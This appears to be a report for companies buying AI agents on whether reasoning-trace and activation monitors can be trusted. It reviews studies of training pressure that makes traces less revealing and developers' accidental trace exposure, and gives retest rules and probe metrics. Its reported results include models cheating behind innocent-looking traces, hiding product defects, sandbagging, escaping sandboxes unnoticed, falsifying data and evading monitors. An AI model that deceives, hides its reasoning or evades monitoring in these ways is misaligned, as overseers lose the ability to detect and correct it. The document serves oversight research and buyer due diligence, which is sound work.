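The monitor did badly on mathematics and Lean even when its verdict had no effect on the reward. The models wrote what looked like real working, often with correct steps, and then gave an answer that exploited the flaw. Adding the verdict to the reward made detection worse on all three tasks, and on Lean it was followed by more cheating. A developer's assurance that no monitor was used in training therefore doesn't show that the traces are informative.

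*Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Hadida and others in which supervising only a model's outputs made its traces less revealing, including on tasks the model hadn't been trained on. This may happen because traces and answers share parameters, as Korbak and colleagues suggested.

Even a routine training setting may affect whether a model's traces match its output. Golechha, Black and Bloom, who work on model transparency at AISI, told models about weaknesses in a coding environment and asked them not to exploit these weaknesses, but the models learned to do so anyway. In one run, the researchers used a common penalty for drifting too far from the model's original behaviour, and the model cheated with traces that didn't match its output. In a run without the penalty, the traces did match. The penalty may have kept the traces close to ordinary, innocent-looking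 text while the reward changed the answers. With only two runs to compare, the difference could also be due to chance.

Developers also have a commercial reason to shorten traces, because every reasoning token costs money. *Monitorability Is Trainable* measured the effect of training that penalised long responses. After 200 steps, an automated judge's monitorability score for OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B fell from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4 on a set of hard science questions. This modest loss came from a penalty unrelated to misconduct.

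Korbak and colleagues describe two slower ways that training can come to favour clean-looking traces. If the people who rate a model's answers can also see its traces, the traces may affect their ratings, and a reward model trained on those ratings will carry that effect into training. Developers may also use trace monitoring to find and fix flaws in their training tasks. Over several generations of models, that could favour traces that don't draw attention, which the paper calls "evolutionary pressure".

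Finally, training on text about monitoring may make a model's traces less revealing, even without any reward. Haskins and others fine-tuned GPT-OSS-120B on invented documents that taught it to conceal product defects from customers. They added documents describing a trace monitor and a threat to shut the model down if the monitor caught it reasoning about concealment. None of the documents contained an example of disguised reasoning, but the model's traces became less revealing while it kept denying defects. A company that fine-tunes a support agent on its internal documents might want to leave out those describing how it monitors the agent, although nobody seems to have tested whether ordinary company documents have this effect.

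### Developers' accidental exposures

Anthropic and OpenAI both try to keep traces out of the training reward, and both have failed at times. In its April 2026 risk report for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had given reward code access to the model's traces in about 8% of its reinforcement learning episodes. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. It occurred in a small set of science and engineering problems and in two areas that cover much of what companies want agents to do: office tasks and operating software through a graphical interface.

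In some of these episodes, the traces went to preference models, which score text by how good it seems. Anthropic doesn't know whether this significantly changed the model's reasoning, but thinks it plausibly had some effect on the model's ability to reason opaquely or keep secrets.

*Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes an earlier error that exposed traces to the reward in fewer than 0.01% of samples for Opus 4.6, mostly near the end of training. Traces from Claude Opus 4 had also reached the reward, apparently because Anthropic hadn't clearly decided whether to prevent it. Redwood thinks that inspecting 100 random examples of what the reward code received would probably have caught the 8% error. If the examples are representative, the chance of missing it is about 1 in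 4,000. The same inspection would have had about a 1% chance of catching the smaller error.

Redwood Research praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its models' reasoning traces out of training. OpenAI then built a system to detect whether graders, the language models that score attempts, had been reading traces, ran it on past training, and found that some had. The affected grader scored 1.5% of attempts for GPT-5.4 Thinking, according to Redwood's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*.

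OpenAI concluded that the exposure probably did little harm. The grader's access to the traces had no easily measured effect on its scores, and the models' monitorability scores stayed fairly constant over the affected stages. OpenAI also retrained GPT-5.4 Instant and found its score unaffected, but it didn't retrain GPT-5.4 Thinking. In most of its follow-up experiments, training on more exposed samples than any released model had received did not noticeably change the traces.

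Redwood mostly agrees, and says the evidence removed about 80% of the concern it would otherwise have had. Its remaining concern is about rare statements. Suppose a model mentions a dangerous goal in one in 1,000 of the exposed attempts, and the grader lowers the score each time. That would be 15 in every million attempts overall. Training could teach the model to stop mentioning the goal without changing any average that OpenAI measured. Redwood considers it unlikely (about 3%) that training suppressed such statements. It also notes that the total amount of reinforcement learning is a commercial secret, so outsiders can't easily judge how much a small share matters.

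The stable monitorability scores are fairly reassuring for a retailer worried about false reason codes, because a large change in ordinary traces would probably show up in them. They are less useful to a buyer who hopes a trace will expose something the agent would mention only once in 100,000 runs.

Accidental exposure may not be the main problem either. Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt guesses that Claude models write down less of their reasoning than OpenAI's models do, mostly because training on outputs also affects their traces. He suspects the models don't distinguish strongly between the trace and the answer. Models can also pick up habits from older models. Anthropic trains its models early on with transcripts from previous ones, and that chain goes back to models that had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. Researchers still disagree about why GPT-6 Astra is harder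 to monitor than its predecessors.

### Training that makes traces more informative

*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* disputes the view that developers should keep all training pressure off traces. It argues that training on imperfect signs of good behaviour can still produce good behaviour, and offers today's fairly well-behaved models as evidence. The payoff table allows for this when honest work is easy for the agent and misuse that the trace doesn't reveal is hard, because the penalty then encourages honest work. But a buyer can't tell from the number of alerts whether those conditions hold.

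*Monitorability Is Trainable* takes a different approach and rewards traces for being informative. For each prompt, the model writes several traces, each followed by an output. The reward for a trace depends on how much better it predicts its own output than the other traces do:

reward = [log P(output given its own trace) − log (average P(output given each trace))] ÷ output length

Suppose the refund agent writes four traces for one request, and one of them leads to a refusal. The refusal has a probability of 0.9 given that trace and 0.3 given each of the other three, for an average of 0.45. The trace makes the refusal twice as likely as average, so its reward is log 2, or about 0.69, before dividing by length. If the refusal were equally likely after all four traces, the reward would be zero.

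The method doesn't use a monitor, so the model gets no feedback about what a particular monitor misses. The method focuses on the least informative traces. It also penalises the model for changing which outputs follow from a given trace, which discourages the model from giving familiar words private meanings.

Anwar and colleagues tried it on a model they had trained to evade a monitor on the Python tasks. Cheating fell from 86% to 27% of attempts, and the share of correct solutions rose from 11% to 49%. The monitor's recall rose from 1% to 37%, while its false-positive rate rose from 2.9% to 3.9%. Undetected cheating therefore fell from about 85% of attempts to about 17%. Much of that improvement came from the model cheating less, since the monitor still missed most of the remaining cheating. Rewarding the model simply for writing longer traces raised recall to only 4%.

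The results were better for the support agent that concealed product defects. It had been denying 56% of the defects customers asked about, and the monitor caught 40% of those denials. After the new training, it denied 25%, and the monitor caught 93%. It was still much less honest than the original model, which had denied fewer than 1% before it read the documents.

The method also helped models whose traces had not been deliberately damaged. On three sets of harmful requests, a monitor that read part of the trace became 5 to 11 percentage points better at predicting whether the response would be safe, with safe and unsafe responses weighted equally.

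One aim of the paper is to avoid training models to evade monitors better, which it says "cannot be guaranteed by a training objective". A check on science questions found no meaningful increase in controllability after adjusting for trace length. The paper says further work must establish how well the gains survive more training and deliberate attempts at evasion, especially as models get better at reasoning without writing anything down. The method addresses traces that lack information, but doesn't directly address traces people can't follow or monitors that misread clear ones. Extending it to multi-step agents would be expensive. The paper also warns that good benchmark results could create "misplaced confidence in traces that fail under other monitors or deployment conditions", and recommends keeping other safeguards.

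An earlier result from the equation test, where the reward itself favoured fooling the monitor, shows one of these limits. Anwar and colleagues added a similar reward for informative traces, but the 7-billion-parameter model still fooled the monitor 80% of the time until they also improved the monitor's instructions.

If a developer rewards clean-looking traces in training, a buyer should ask what share of misconduct the monitor catches in uses like the buyer's own, since a higher average score may come from traces on other subjects.

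### What buyers do with alerts

Reading traces while an agent works doesn't change the model, so it creates no training pressure. Problems begin when the alerts influence what the company trains, writes or buys.

Suppose the refund agent has handled 1,000 awkward requests. It applied the policy in 900, misused the code openly in 80, and misused it with an unrevealing trace in 20. At the flag rates in the payoff table, the monitor passes 882 honest runs, eight open misuses and 18 unrevealing ones. If the retailer uses the monitor to block payments, the monitor works well, stopping 74 of the 100 bad refunds.

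Suppose it then fine-tunes the agent on the 908 runs that passed. These contain far less misuse than the original 1,000, but unrevealing misuse has grown from a fifth of all misuse to more than two thirds, and the agent will learn from those examples. This effect on the agent is inferred from the arithmetic, because the experiments by Anwar and colleagues put the monitor's verdict into a reinforcement learning reward instead of using it to filter examples. Anthropic treats such filtering as a form of training on traces. It used filters that could read traces on some of its training data, and it lists this as an exception to its rule against training on traces.

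The retailer can avoid the problem by checking each refund against the order history and removing all 100 bad ones from the training examples, whatever their traces contain.

Rewriting the agent's instructions is more common than fine-tuning, and it can go wrong in a similar way. If alerts fall by half after the retailer asks for shorter and more professional notes, the agent may be behaving better or just writing less. In the closest test, Anthropic asked Mythos Preview to rewrite records of cheating so that its training monitor would be less likely to catch it. After one attempt, detection rates fell by 1% to 60%, but every case stayed above the level that Anthropic treats as a severe issue. After up to 50 attempts, with access to the monitor's reasoning between rounds, about 40% of the cases fell below that level.

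That model was trying to evade the monitor, and a retailer's staff presumably wouldn't be. But they would still see the monitor's explanations and keep only the versions that drew fewer alerts. It is an inference that this would weaken detection in an ordinary company, but the number of rounds plainly mattered in Anthropic's test. The retailer can protect itself by running its invented orders each time it changes the instructions and counting how often the agent misuses the code.

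Choosing a model by its alert count is a milder form of selection. MacDermott, in *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one*, argues that a detector remains informative when it is used only to choose among finished models, because nobody trained those models to pass it. The detector's quality still limits the benefit. In one of MacDermott's examples, 1% of candidate models are aligned and those are twice as likely to pass as the others, so only about 2% of the models that pass are aligned.

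Alert counts are a particularly weak detector because they depend on both how often a model misbehaves and how much its traces reveal. Suppose model A misuses the code in 20 of 10,000 requests and the monitor catches 80% of the cases. Model B misuses it in 40, but the monitor catches only 20% because B's traces are less revealing. With a false-positive rate of 2% for both, A produces about 216 alerts and B about 207. A retailer that picked the model with fewer alerts would get twice as much misuse and be much less likely to notice it.

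If many companies bought models this way, developers would have a commercial reason to produce cleaner-looking traces, even if no buyer trained a model. Korbak and colleagues describe this kind of evolutionary pressure in a developer's training runs, and extending it to the market is also an inference.

| What the buyer does | Pressure on traces | Evidence | Safer alternative |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
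| Reads traces or blocks actions at run time | None, if the results stay out of training | Follows from how training works | Keep alerts out of training data |
| Fine-tunes with the monitor's verdict in the reward | Direct | Tested on small models, and detection fell sharply | Reward facts that the company can check |
| Fine-tunes on runs that drew no alert | Direct | Inference | Remove bad runs using order records |
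| Rewrites instructions until alerts stop | Selection by staff | Inference, with a related test by Anthropic | Rerun known cases after every change |
| Chooses the model with fewest alerts | Selection among finished models | Inference | Compare misconduct and recall on the same known cases |

Anthropic's practice is a useful model for a company that wants to learn from alerts. It doesn't train directly on its monitors' outputs. When a monitor reveals a problem, staff look for the cause, build a separate test that reproduces it, and write training data that differs from both. The monitor can then be used to check independently whether the fix worked. Anthropic acknowledges that the alerts still influence training indirectly.

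### Questions for the developer and vendor

A buyer can put these questions to the developer about the exact model it plans to use:

- Could any reward code, grader or preference model read traces during training? If so, in what share of episodes, on which kinds of task, and how close to the end?
- How did you check? Redwood suggests changing only the trace in a sample of attempts and seeing whether the reward changes.
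- Did you train the model on transcripts from earlier models, and did anyone filter or grade the traces in them?
- Did training penalise long traces, or show traces to the people rating answers?
- How did recall change between the start and end of reinforcement learning, and for which kinds of misconduct?
- Which monitors and probes do you keep out of training so that they remain independent tests?

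The vendor should answer a different set:

- Does anyone use our alerts or traces to train a model, including yours?
- When your product suggests new instructions for an agent, how do you establish that misconduct fell along with the alerts?
- Have you measured recall before and after a customer fine-tuned its agent, on cases that played no part in the fine-tuning?
- Which of your tests used models whose training had exposed their traces to a reward?

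The answer about checking deserves the most attention. OpenAI found its exposure only after building a system to look for it, and Anthropic trained several models before noticing its 8% error. A developer that reports a small exposure and explains its measurement method gives the buyer more useful information than one that answers "no" without checking.

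## Why a monitor must be tested again after each model update

The answers to those questions apply to one model, and so do the results of the retailer's own trial. Suppose its monitor caught 150 of 200 known cases of misconduct while the refund agent ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the retailer then moves the agent to GPT-6 Astra. The monitor now reads text from a different model, so the 75% recall applies only to the agent as it ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

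### When a model has to write its reasoning down

*When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons et al., 2025) gives the main reason to expect a monitor to keep working after a model update. Earlier experiments had caught models leaving things out of their traces, often on tasks a model could do without a trace. Emmons and colleagues made the misbehaviour hard enough that the model had to reason in writing to carry it out, and that reasoning appeared in the trace. Models could learn to obscure their intentions, but only with a great deal of help.

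OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a similar test on a much stronger model. Researchers gave Astra a programming job and told it to solve a mathematics problem on the side without a monitor noticing. They picked problems that took Astra between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens to solve, so it couldn't solve them without writing out its reasoning. Astra solved them, but a monitor that read both the trace and the actions detected the side task every time. That monitor only had to detect irrelevant mathematics, which is easier than detecting misconduct of an unknown kind.

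The condition still seems to hold where it applies, but a model can need a trace for a task and still leave the incriminating part out of it. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) describes levels of necessity rather than a yes-or-no property. A vendor that cites Emmons and colleagues should say how much of the misconduct it monitors requires written reasoning, since a model needs almost none to give a false reason code.

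### How much a model can do without writing

As models improve, they need a reasoning trace for fewer tasks. AISI measures this with competition mathematics problems that the model must answer immediately. It rates each problem's difficulty by how many minutes a strong student would need, then finds the difficulty at which the model succeeds half the time. The system card lists this as 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI's December report gives about 40 minutes for Astra and about six for the best earlier model, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026).

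AISI warned in September that some of the problems might have been in Astra's training data, which would inflate its score. Refund decisions also differ from competition mathematics, but few of them would take a clerk half an hour.

Astra produces empty or nearly empty reasoning traces more often than GPT-5.6 Sol does. Customers can therefore get something close to a version of Astra with reasoning switched off, although OpenAI doesn't plan to sell one.

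### How well a model can control its trace

In March 2026, OpenAI published a study of how well 13 reasoning models could control their reasoning traces. Each task paired an ordinary benchmark problem with an instruction about the trace, such as using only lowercase letters or avoiding certain words. The frontier models complied in 0.1% to 15.4% of traces. They often noted in the trace that they were failing to comply, but still did not correct it. Telling them that someone was monitoring them raised compliance only slightly.

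The models had far more control over their answers than over their reasoning traces. *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control Their Chains of Thought* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed such instructions in 2.7% of traces and 61.9% of final outputs. OpenAI concluded that controllability was unlikely to be a major risk at the time, but called the test an early warning and promised to report it for future models.

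The warning came six months later, when Astra complied in 60.9% of traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and GPT-5.5 Thinking in 1.7%. These three figures can be compared with each other, but the 15.4% from March can't be compared with Astra's 60.9%, because the March range covered traces of all lengths and longer traces are harder to control. AISI's own test measured 93% compliance for Astra and 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol, again with much less control over long stretches of reasoning.

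A model that can write its trace in lowercase won't necessarily hide anything. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) compared controllability with monitorability across 12 models and found that the relationship varied with the instruction and the monitoring test. A buyer can treat a jump in controllability as a reason to retest the monitor, but can't use it to estimate the monitor's loss of recall.

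### Astra's results when nobody asks it to evade

OpenAI ran Guan and colleagues' tests on Astra, using three monitors. One read only the trace, one read only the actions and outputs, and one read everything. The first group of results comes from ordinary conditions, in which nothing encouraged the model to avoid detection.

The trace-only monitor did worse on Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol at most trace lengths, and the monitor that read everything did worse at most output lengths. The action-only monitor did better on Astra. The monitors with access to the trace still substantially outperformed the action-only monitor, so Astra's traces remain useful for monitoring.

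Most of the loss came from short traces that omitted or weakened the evidence. In several tests, the gap largely closed when Astra wrote as much as GPT-5.6 Sol. The gap was especially wide at medium reasoning effort, where Astra writes much less than its predecessor. A company that lowers the effort setting to save money may also weaken its monitor.

Longer traces didn't always help. In one set of health questions, the researchers inserted a patient's opinion. It shifted Astra's answers, but the trace contained what looked like an independent reason. The lender with the colleague's note would have the same problem. In a coding test, Astra tended to describe a forbidden workaround as normal engineering, while GPT-5.6 Sol more openly called it a bypass. OpenAI doesn't think Astra's description was necessarily deliberate.

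Some of the apparent improvements were also misleading. In one test, the action-only monitor's better score came mostly from two cases that it had missed on GPT-5.6 Sol. In another, Astra concealed a leak of confidential figures less skilfully than its predecessor, though OpenAI says Astra intended to conceal at least as much. A buyer's staff can notice either problem only by reading the individual cases, and they should do so when a retest comes out surprisingly well.

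### Astra's results under adversarial conditions

The second group of tests encouraged or instructed Astra to misbehave without being seen. The results show what Astra can do under pressure, but they are little help in estimating how often it would misbehave this way in a shop's refund system.

| What researchers told Astra to do | Monitor that read only the trace | Monitor that also read the actions |
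| --- | --- | --- |
| Sabotage simulated OpenAI services | Astra evaded it substantially more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did | A sensitive monitor missed almost nothing, but the production system sometimes failed to assign its most urgent priority |
| Break out of a sandbox | Astra evaded it, mainly at low reasoning effort | No successful evasion |
| Attack a decoy server | Caught every attack at first, and fewer once Astra had been told about the monitor | Caught every attack |
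| Deliberately fail questions about dangerous knowledge, and avoid detection | Caught under 11%, against nearly 100% for GPT-5.6 Sol | The first layer of the production system caught almost nothing, for either model |

The decoy result is the most relevant to companies. Researchers had to instruct Astra to attack the server because it rarely did so unprompted, but they didn't have to instruct it to hide. A sentence telling it that a monitor was reading its trace made the trace much shorter and lowered the monitor's recall. A similar sentence had no such effect in the dangerous-knowledge test. If a company's standing instructions mention monitoring, its test should use those instructions.

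The monitor that read everything did well wherever the misconduct involved a recognisable action. Deliberate failure involves no such action, because a wrong answer looks the same whether the model chose it or didn't know better. OpenAI says it probably couldn't catch covert underperformance reliably. Some enterprise misconduct, such as deleting a customer database, is obvious from the tool call, but a false reason code often isn't.

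OpenAI also found no sign that Astra hides reasoning inside unrelated text. The company infers that the risk of evasion may largely be limited to tasks that need little reasoning (*Safety overview*, 2026). AISI could generally follow the raw traces, though they were more compressed than before and contained more phrases of unclear meaning.

Missing reasoning summaries may matter more to most customers. AISI often received no summary through the interface customers use, and up to 80% were missing on long simulated hacking tasks. A vendor's monitor that depends on those summaries would have little to analyze, however informative the raw trace was.

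### Better behaviour, less visibility

OpenAI found Astra better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning more likely to keep to its instructions and permissions. OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks with each model, and its monitor flagged 34 of Astra's responses as seriously misaligned, compared with 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's. However, the monitor flagged Astra more often for searching for credentials. Astra's traces also mentioned a possible test in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI left out those cases, Astra still had about 57% fewer flags for serious misalignment.

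A monitor produced those counts, so some of the drop could reflect misconduct it missed. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, has evidence that doesn't depend on reading traces. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. But Apollo gives little weight to such low rates because Astra so often recognised that it was being tested.

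Astra did less well in AISI's simulated security exercises, where it attacked targets outside its assignment in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. The claim that Astra behaves better than its predecessor looks reasonable, but a buyer can't use these tests to measure the improvement. A buyer whose agent now runs on GPT-6.2 Astra also can't assume that either part of the September result, the better behaviour or the weaker traces, still applies.

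### Action-only monitors need retesting too

A company could respond by no longer using traces and monitoring only actions. Astra's higher action-only scores seem to support this, but AISI's test of another developer's model suggests otherwise.

AISI instructed models to break out of simulated sandboxes while a monitor checked only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without an alert in 45% of the attempts it carried out, 凤凰网科技 reports. Earlier models did so in below 15% of theirs. The rate was 32% for the newest model AISI tested, code-named DERWENT, from an unnamed developer. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

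The 45% figure excludes the 64% of runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused the task. Across all runs, it escaped unnoticed in about 16%. The model was also a pre-release version with its safeguards off, so customers would see different results. Only the direction of change between models carries over, and buyers can't learn that from an old trial.

AISI had expected some of this. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) drew on 25 expert interviews and concluded that current oversight methods rest on foundations likely to erode unless somebody intervenes. It recommended that developers track and report such changes. By December, in the technical report accompanying AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), Taylor and colleagues wrote that many of the relevant properties were weakening, "some faster than we anticipated".

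### The dispute over causes

OpenAI attributes Astra's lower monitorability mostly to rising capability. It says in the system card that it is fairly confident training involved no significant grading of reasoning traces. It also found that controllability rose during reinforcement learning, which hadn't happened with its earlier models, and that the ability to work without a reasoning trace rose at the same time.

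In OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Wang and colleagues examined the stages of training separately. Models with lower perplexity, meaning they predict text better after pretraining, could do more without a trace, and some architecture changes had the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated text could increase controllability. Wang and colleagues call controllability and the ability to work without a trace imperfect proxies for monitorability, but they expect traces to become harder to monitor as models get more intelligent. In a LessWrong post, *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026), draganover collects further evidence on perplexity and asks all large developers to publish how it relates to what their models can do without a trace. OpenAI has done this, and Anthropic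 has published perplexity scores.

Critics think capability can't explain all of the fall, which was larger than earlier trends suggested. The March study also found that reinforcement learning reduces controllability, by more than a factor of ten in one small open-weight model, but Astra showed the opposite. One possible cause is the training data, which now includes a lot of public writing about how AI companies monitor traces.

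The other suspect is architecture. The Information reported that Astra uses a looped transformer, which runs text through the same layers several times before producing each token. This adds serial computation that never appears in writing:

effective depth = number of layers × number of loops

A 48-layer model that loops four times has an effective depth of 192. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said that the computational depth of the company's current models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), Pachocki added that training is part of the explanation, since models now mix reasoning with conversation and tool use, and developers have to supervise much of that.

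*On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* tested the mechanism on small open models whose loop count researchers can change. When one model was instructed to conceal a planted answer, increasing its loops from four to eight lowered its monitorability score on logic questions from 77.9% to 41.8%. The score fell less on science and engineering questions and stayed fairly stable on the other five tasks. Looped models were not systematically harder to monitor than ordinary models of similar size or depth, although that comparison is noisy because the models were trained differently.

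None of this settles what happened to Astra. In the system card, OpenAI rules out architecture only as the cause of greater controllability. It doesn't address the ability to work without a trace, which Wang and colleagues found architecture can affect. Tomek Korbak, an OpenAI researcher at the time, went further and ruled out architecture as a cause of the whole decline, but outsiders can't check this without details of the model.

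A buyer can decide whether to retest without knowing whether OpenAI or its critics are right about the cause, which matters more for planning. If OpenAI is right, most upgrades to a more capable model will make its reasoning somewhat less visible, whichever company develops the model. If the critics are right, any loss of visibility depends on choices that developers could make differently. An update could also make a model easier to monitor, since Anwar and colleagues raised monitorability with an extra stage of training.

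Some of the relevant information will go to regulators. Under the European Union's code of practice, evaluations of monitorability are filed with the EU's AI Office, according to *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026). But a filing about a model in general wouldn't include a recall figure for false reason codes.

### A retest rule

OpenAI says it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit", but the system card doesn't give the limit. A buyer needs to set its own limit and list the changes that trigger a test. The rule below is a proposal based on the evidence above, and no standards body has adopted it.

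| Change | What to rerun |
| --- | --- |
| New agent model, or a new version of the same one | Every known case, with the new model generating new traces |
| Different reasoning effort or summary setting | Every known case at the new setting |
| Fine-tuning, new instructions or new tools for the agent | Every known case, plus new ones for any added tool |
| New monitor model or new instructions for the monitor | Saved transcripts from the current agent, both innocent and not |
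| A jump in missing summaries or very short traces | A sample of known cases, then all of them if recall has fallen |

The first row should apply before the new model handles real money. When the agent changes, the retailer has to run its invented orders again, because replaying old transcripts would only test the monitor on the old model's writing. If the new agent misbehaves less often, the retailer may need many more runs to get 200 cases of misconduct. OpenAI had this difficulty in one coding test, where it couldn't report recall because GPT-5.6 Sol never underperformed on purpose, even when told to.

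The test set should include misconduct that takes one short step, misconduct that takes planning, and misconduct in which the actions alone look innocent. It should also include past incidents. OpenAI tests its internal monitors on recorded incidents as well as simulated attacks. Every rerun must include cases without misconduct, since a new model's writing style can raise the false-positive rate at the old threshold. The retailer should adjust the threshold to restore the original false-positive rate before it compares recall.

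The retailer should choose the minimum recall before it sees the results. Suppose it won't rely on a monitor whose true recall might be below 65%. With 200 cases, the monitor has to catch about 144 for the 95% confidence interval to stay above that level, so the original 150 passed. If the monitor catches 120 on the new model, the retailer should suspend its reliance on it. If it catches 140, the drop from 150 could be chance, but the interval runs from about 63% to 76%, so the retailer should hold off until it has run more cases.

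A trace monitor can pass the test even if reading traces no longer helps it catch much more misconduct. If it catches 146 of the new cases and the action-only monitor catches 145, the retailer could use the action-only monitor, which is cheaper. Each serious type of misconduct should also have its own minimum score, because a monitor can have a good total even when it has stopped working for one type.

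When a monitor fails, Davies and Bearman advise looking for the first of their five conditions that wasn't met. Staff would first check whether the traces exist, then whether staff can read them, and only later whether the monitor misjudged what it read, because a better monitor won't fix missing summaries.

The retailer can keep the monitor running while it suspends reliance on it, but it would no longer treat a refund as safe just because the monitor didn't flag it. It would require staff approval for "faulty" refunds after day 30 until the monitor passes a retest. It could also keep the agent on the old model for as long as the developer offers it.

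The new model may still be the better choice. If the old agent misused the code 20 times a month and the monitor caught 75% of those cases, five got through. If the new agent misuses it 10 times a month and the monitor catches 60%, four get through. The retailer should take both misuse counts from audited order records rather than from alerts.

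## Judging products that read a model's activations

Monitors that read activations become more attractive as models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, because a model has activations whether or not it writes anything. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, gives this as one reason Anthropic's interpretability team now works more on monitoring. The company had found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning in its trace.

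Products that read a model's activations usually need an open-weight model or the developer's agreement. A buyer that has either one still needs to know what the product's score measures. Many of these products are, or probably are, built on probes.

### How to build a probe

Alain and Bengio introduced linear probes in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) to measure how well a straight boundary could separate classes of input at each layer of a network. A vendor can use the same method to trigger alerts.

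For the refund agent, the vendor would collect refunds that people had labelled honest or dishonest, run the agent's model on each one, and record the activations at a chosen layer as a list of numbers, h. It would then fit this formula:

p = sigmoid(w · h + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here w holds one weight for each activation, w · h multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results, and b is a constant. The sigmoid converts the total to a value between 0 and 1. Fitting means adjusting w and b until the dishonest examples score close to 1 and the honest ones close to 0. The vendor then chooses a threshold, and any refund that scores above it raises an alert.

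A real model has thousands of activations per layer, but two are enough to show the calculation. Suppose fitting gives w = (2, −1) and b = −3.

| Refund | h | w · h + b | p |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Honest, used for fitting | (1, 1) | −2 | 0.12 |
| Honest, used for fitting | (2, 2) | −1 | 0.27 |
| Dishonest, used for fitting | (3, 2) | 1 | 0.73 |
| Dishonest, used for fitting | (3, 1) | 2 | 0.88 |
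| Honest, new | (3, 1.5) | 1.5 | 0.82 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the probe classifies all four fitting examples correctly. But it also flags the new refund, which went to a customer whose machine had really broken. Perhaps the first activation rises whenever a conversation is about broken goods, and the honest examples all came from customers who had changed their minds. The probe would then have learned to detect talk of broken goods, and a buyer couldn't tell this from its perfect score on the fitting examples.

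### Why a high AUROC can hide poor recall

Researchers often summarise a probe's performance with AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It equals the chance that a randomly chosen bad case scores above a randomly chosen innocent one. Random guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

Suppose a vendor tests a probe on 100 dishonest refunds and 10,000 honest ones. The probe scores 9,800 of the honest refunds below every dishonest one. The other 200 are for real faults that the customer described vaguely, and they all score above every dishonest refund. The AUROC is a high 0.98, but to catch even one dishonest refund, the retailer has to set the threshold low enough to flag those 200 as well, a false-positive rate of 2%. If its staff can handle a rate of only 1%, the probe's recall is zero.

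A second probe might score 90 of the dishonest refunds above every honest one and do no better than chance on the remaining ten. Its AUROC would be only 0.95, but it would catch 90% of the misconduct with almost no false alerts.

AUROC summarizes performance across all thresholds, including those that would produce more alerts than the staff could review, but a buyer uses only one. The vendor should report recall at the false-positive rate the buyer can tolerate, which was about 0.1% for the company with a million runs a month. Testing at that rate takes thousands of harmless cases.

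### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind developed probes to catch people asking Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. The researchers trained most of the probes only on short prompts and conversations, then tested them on data that differed from the training data in several ways. When setting thresholds, they counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, because attacks are rare.

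The table gives some of the results. The last column shows how Gemini 2.5 Flash did when the researchers asked it to judge the text of each request.

| Test | Probe using the average score | Probe using the highest running average | Probe selected by the researchers | Gemini 2.5 Flash reading text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary short requests flagged | 1.05% | 1.01% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Very long innocent coding requests flagged | 0.5% | 13.55% | 1.23% | 0.7% |
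| Innocent security conversations flagged | 8.20% | 75.41% | 11.48% | 19.67% |
| Short attack requests missed | 13.69% | 11.37% | 8.58% | 8.58% |
| Very long attack requests missed | 99.13% | 1.73% | 3.03% | 6.06% |
| Attacks that developed over several messages missed | 63.32% | 5.41% | 26.25% | 13.51% |

The first probe scores every token and averages the scores. It missed about one in seven short attacks but nearly all of the long ones, which buried a harmful request in a huge amount of code. A 200-token request in a 900,000-token prompt accounts for about 0.02% of the scores being averaged.

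The researchers trained the second probe in the same way but scored each prompt by its highest running average, so a short harmful passage could raise an alert by itself. That fixed the problem with long attacks, but the probe also flagged 75.41% of the innocent security conversations. Every percentage on that test is a multiple of 1/61, which suggests that it used 61 conversations. If so, the 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from about 63% to 85%, and even at 63% the probe would be useless to a company that sells security software.

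The selected probe takes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest. It handled long prompts well without training on any. No method was best on every test. An older design did slightly better overall when the researchers trained it on long prompts, but this took 22 times the training resources.

On a weighted error rate combining all the tests, the selected probe scored 2.64% and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 2.04%, with wide uncertainty. The paper calls its best probes "comparable" to the language models in one place and better in another, but these figures fit "comparable" more closely. The probes' main advantage is that they cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as the language models.

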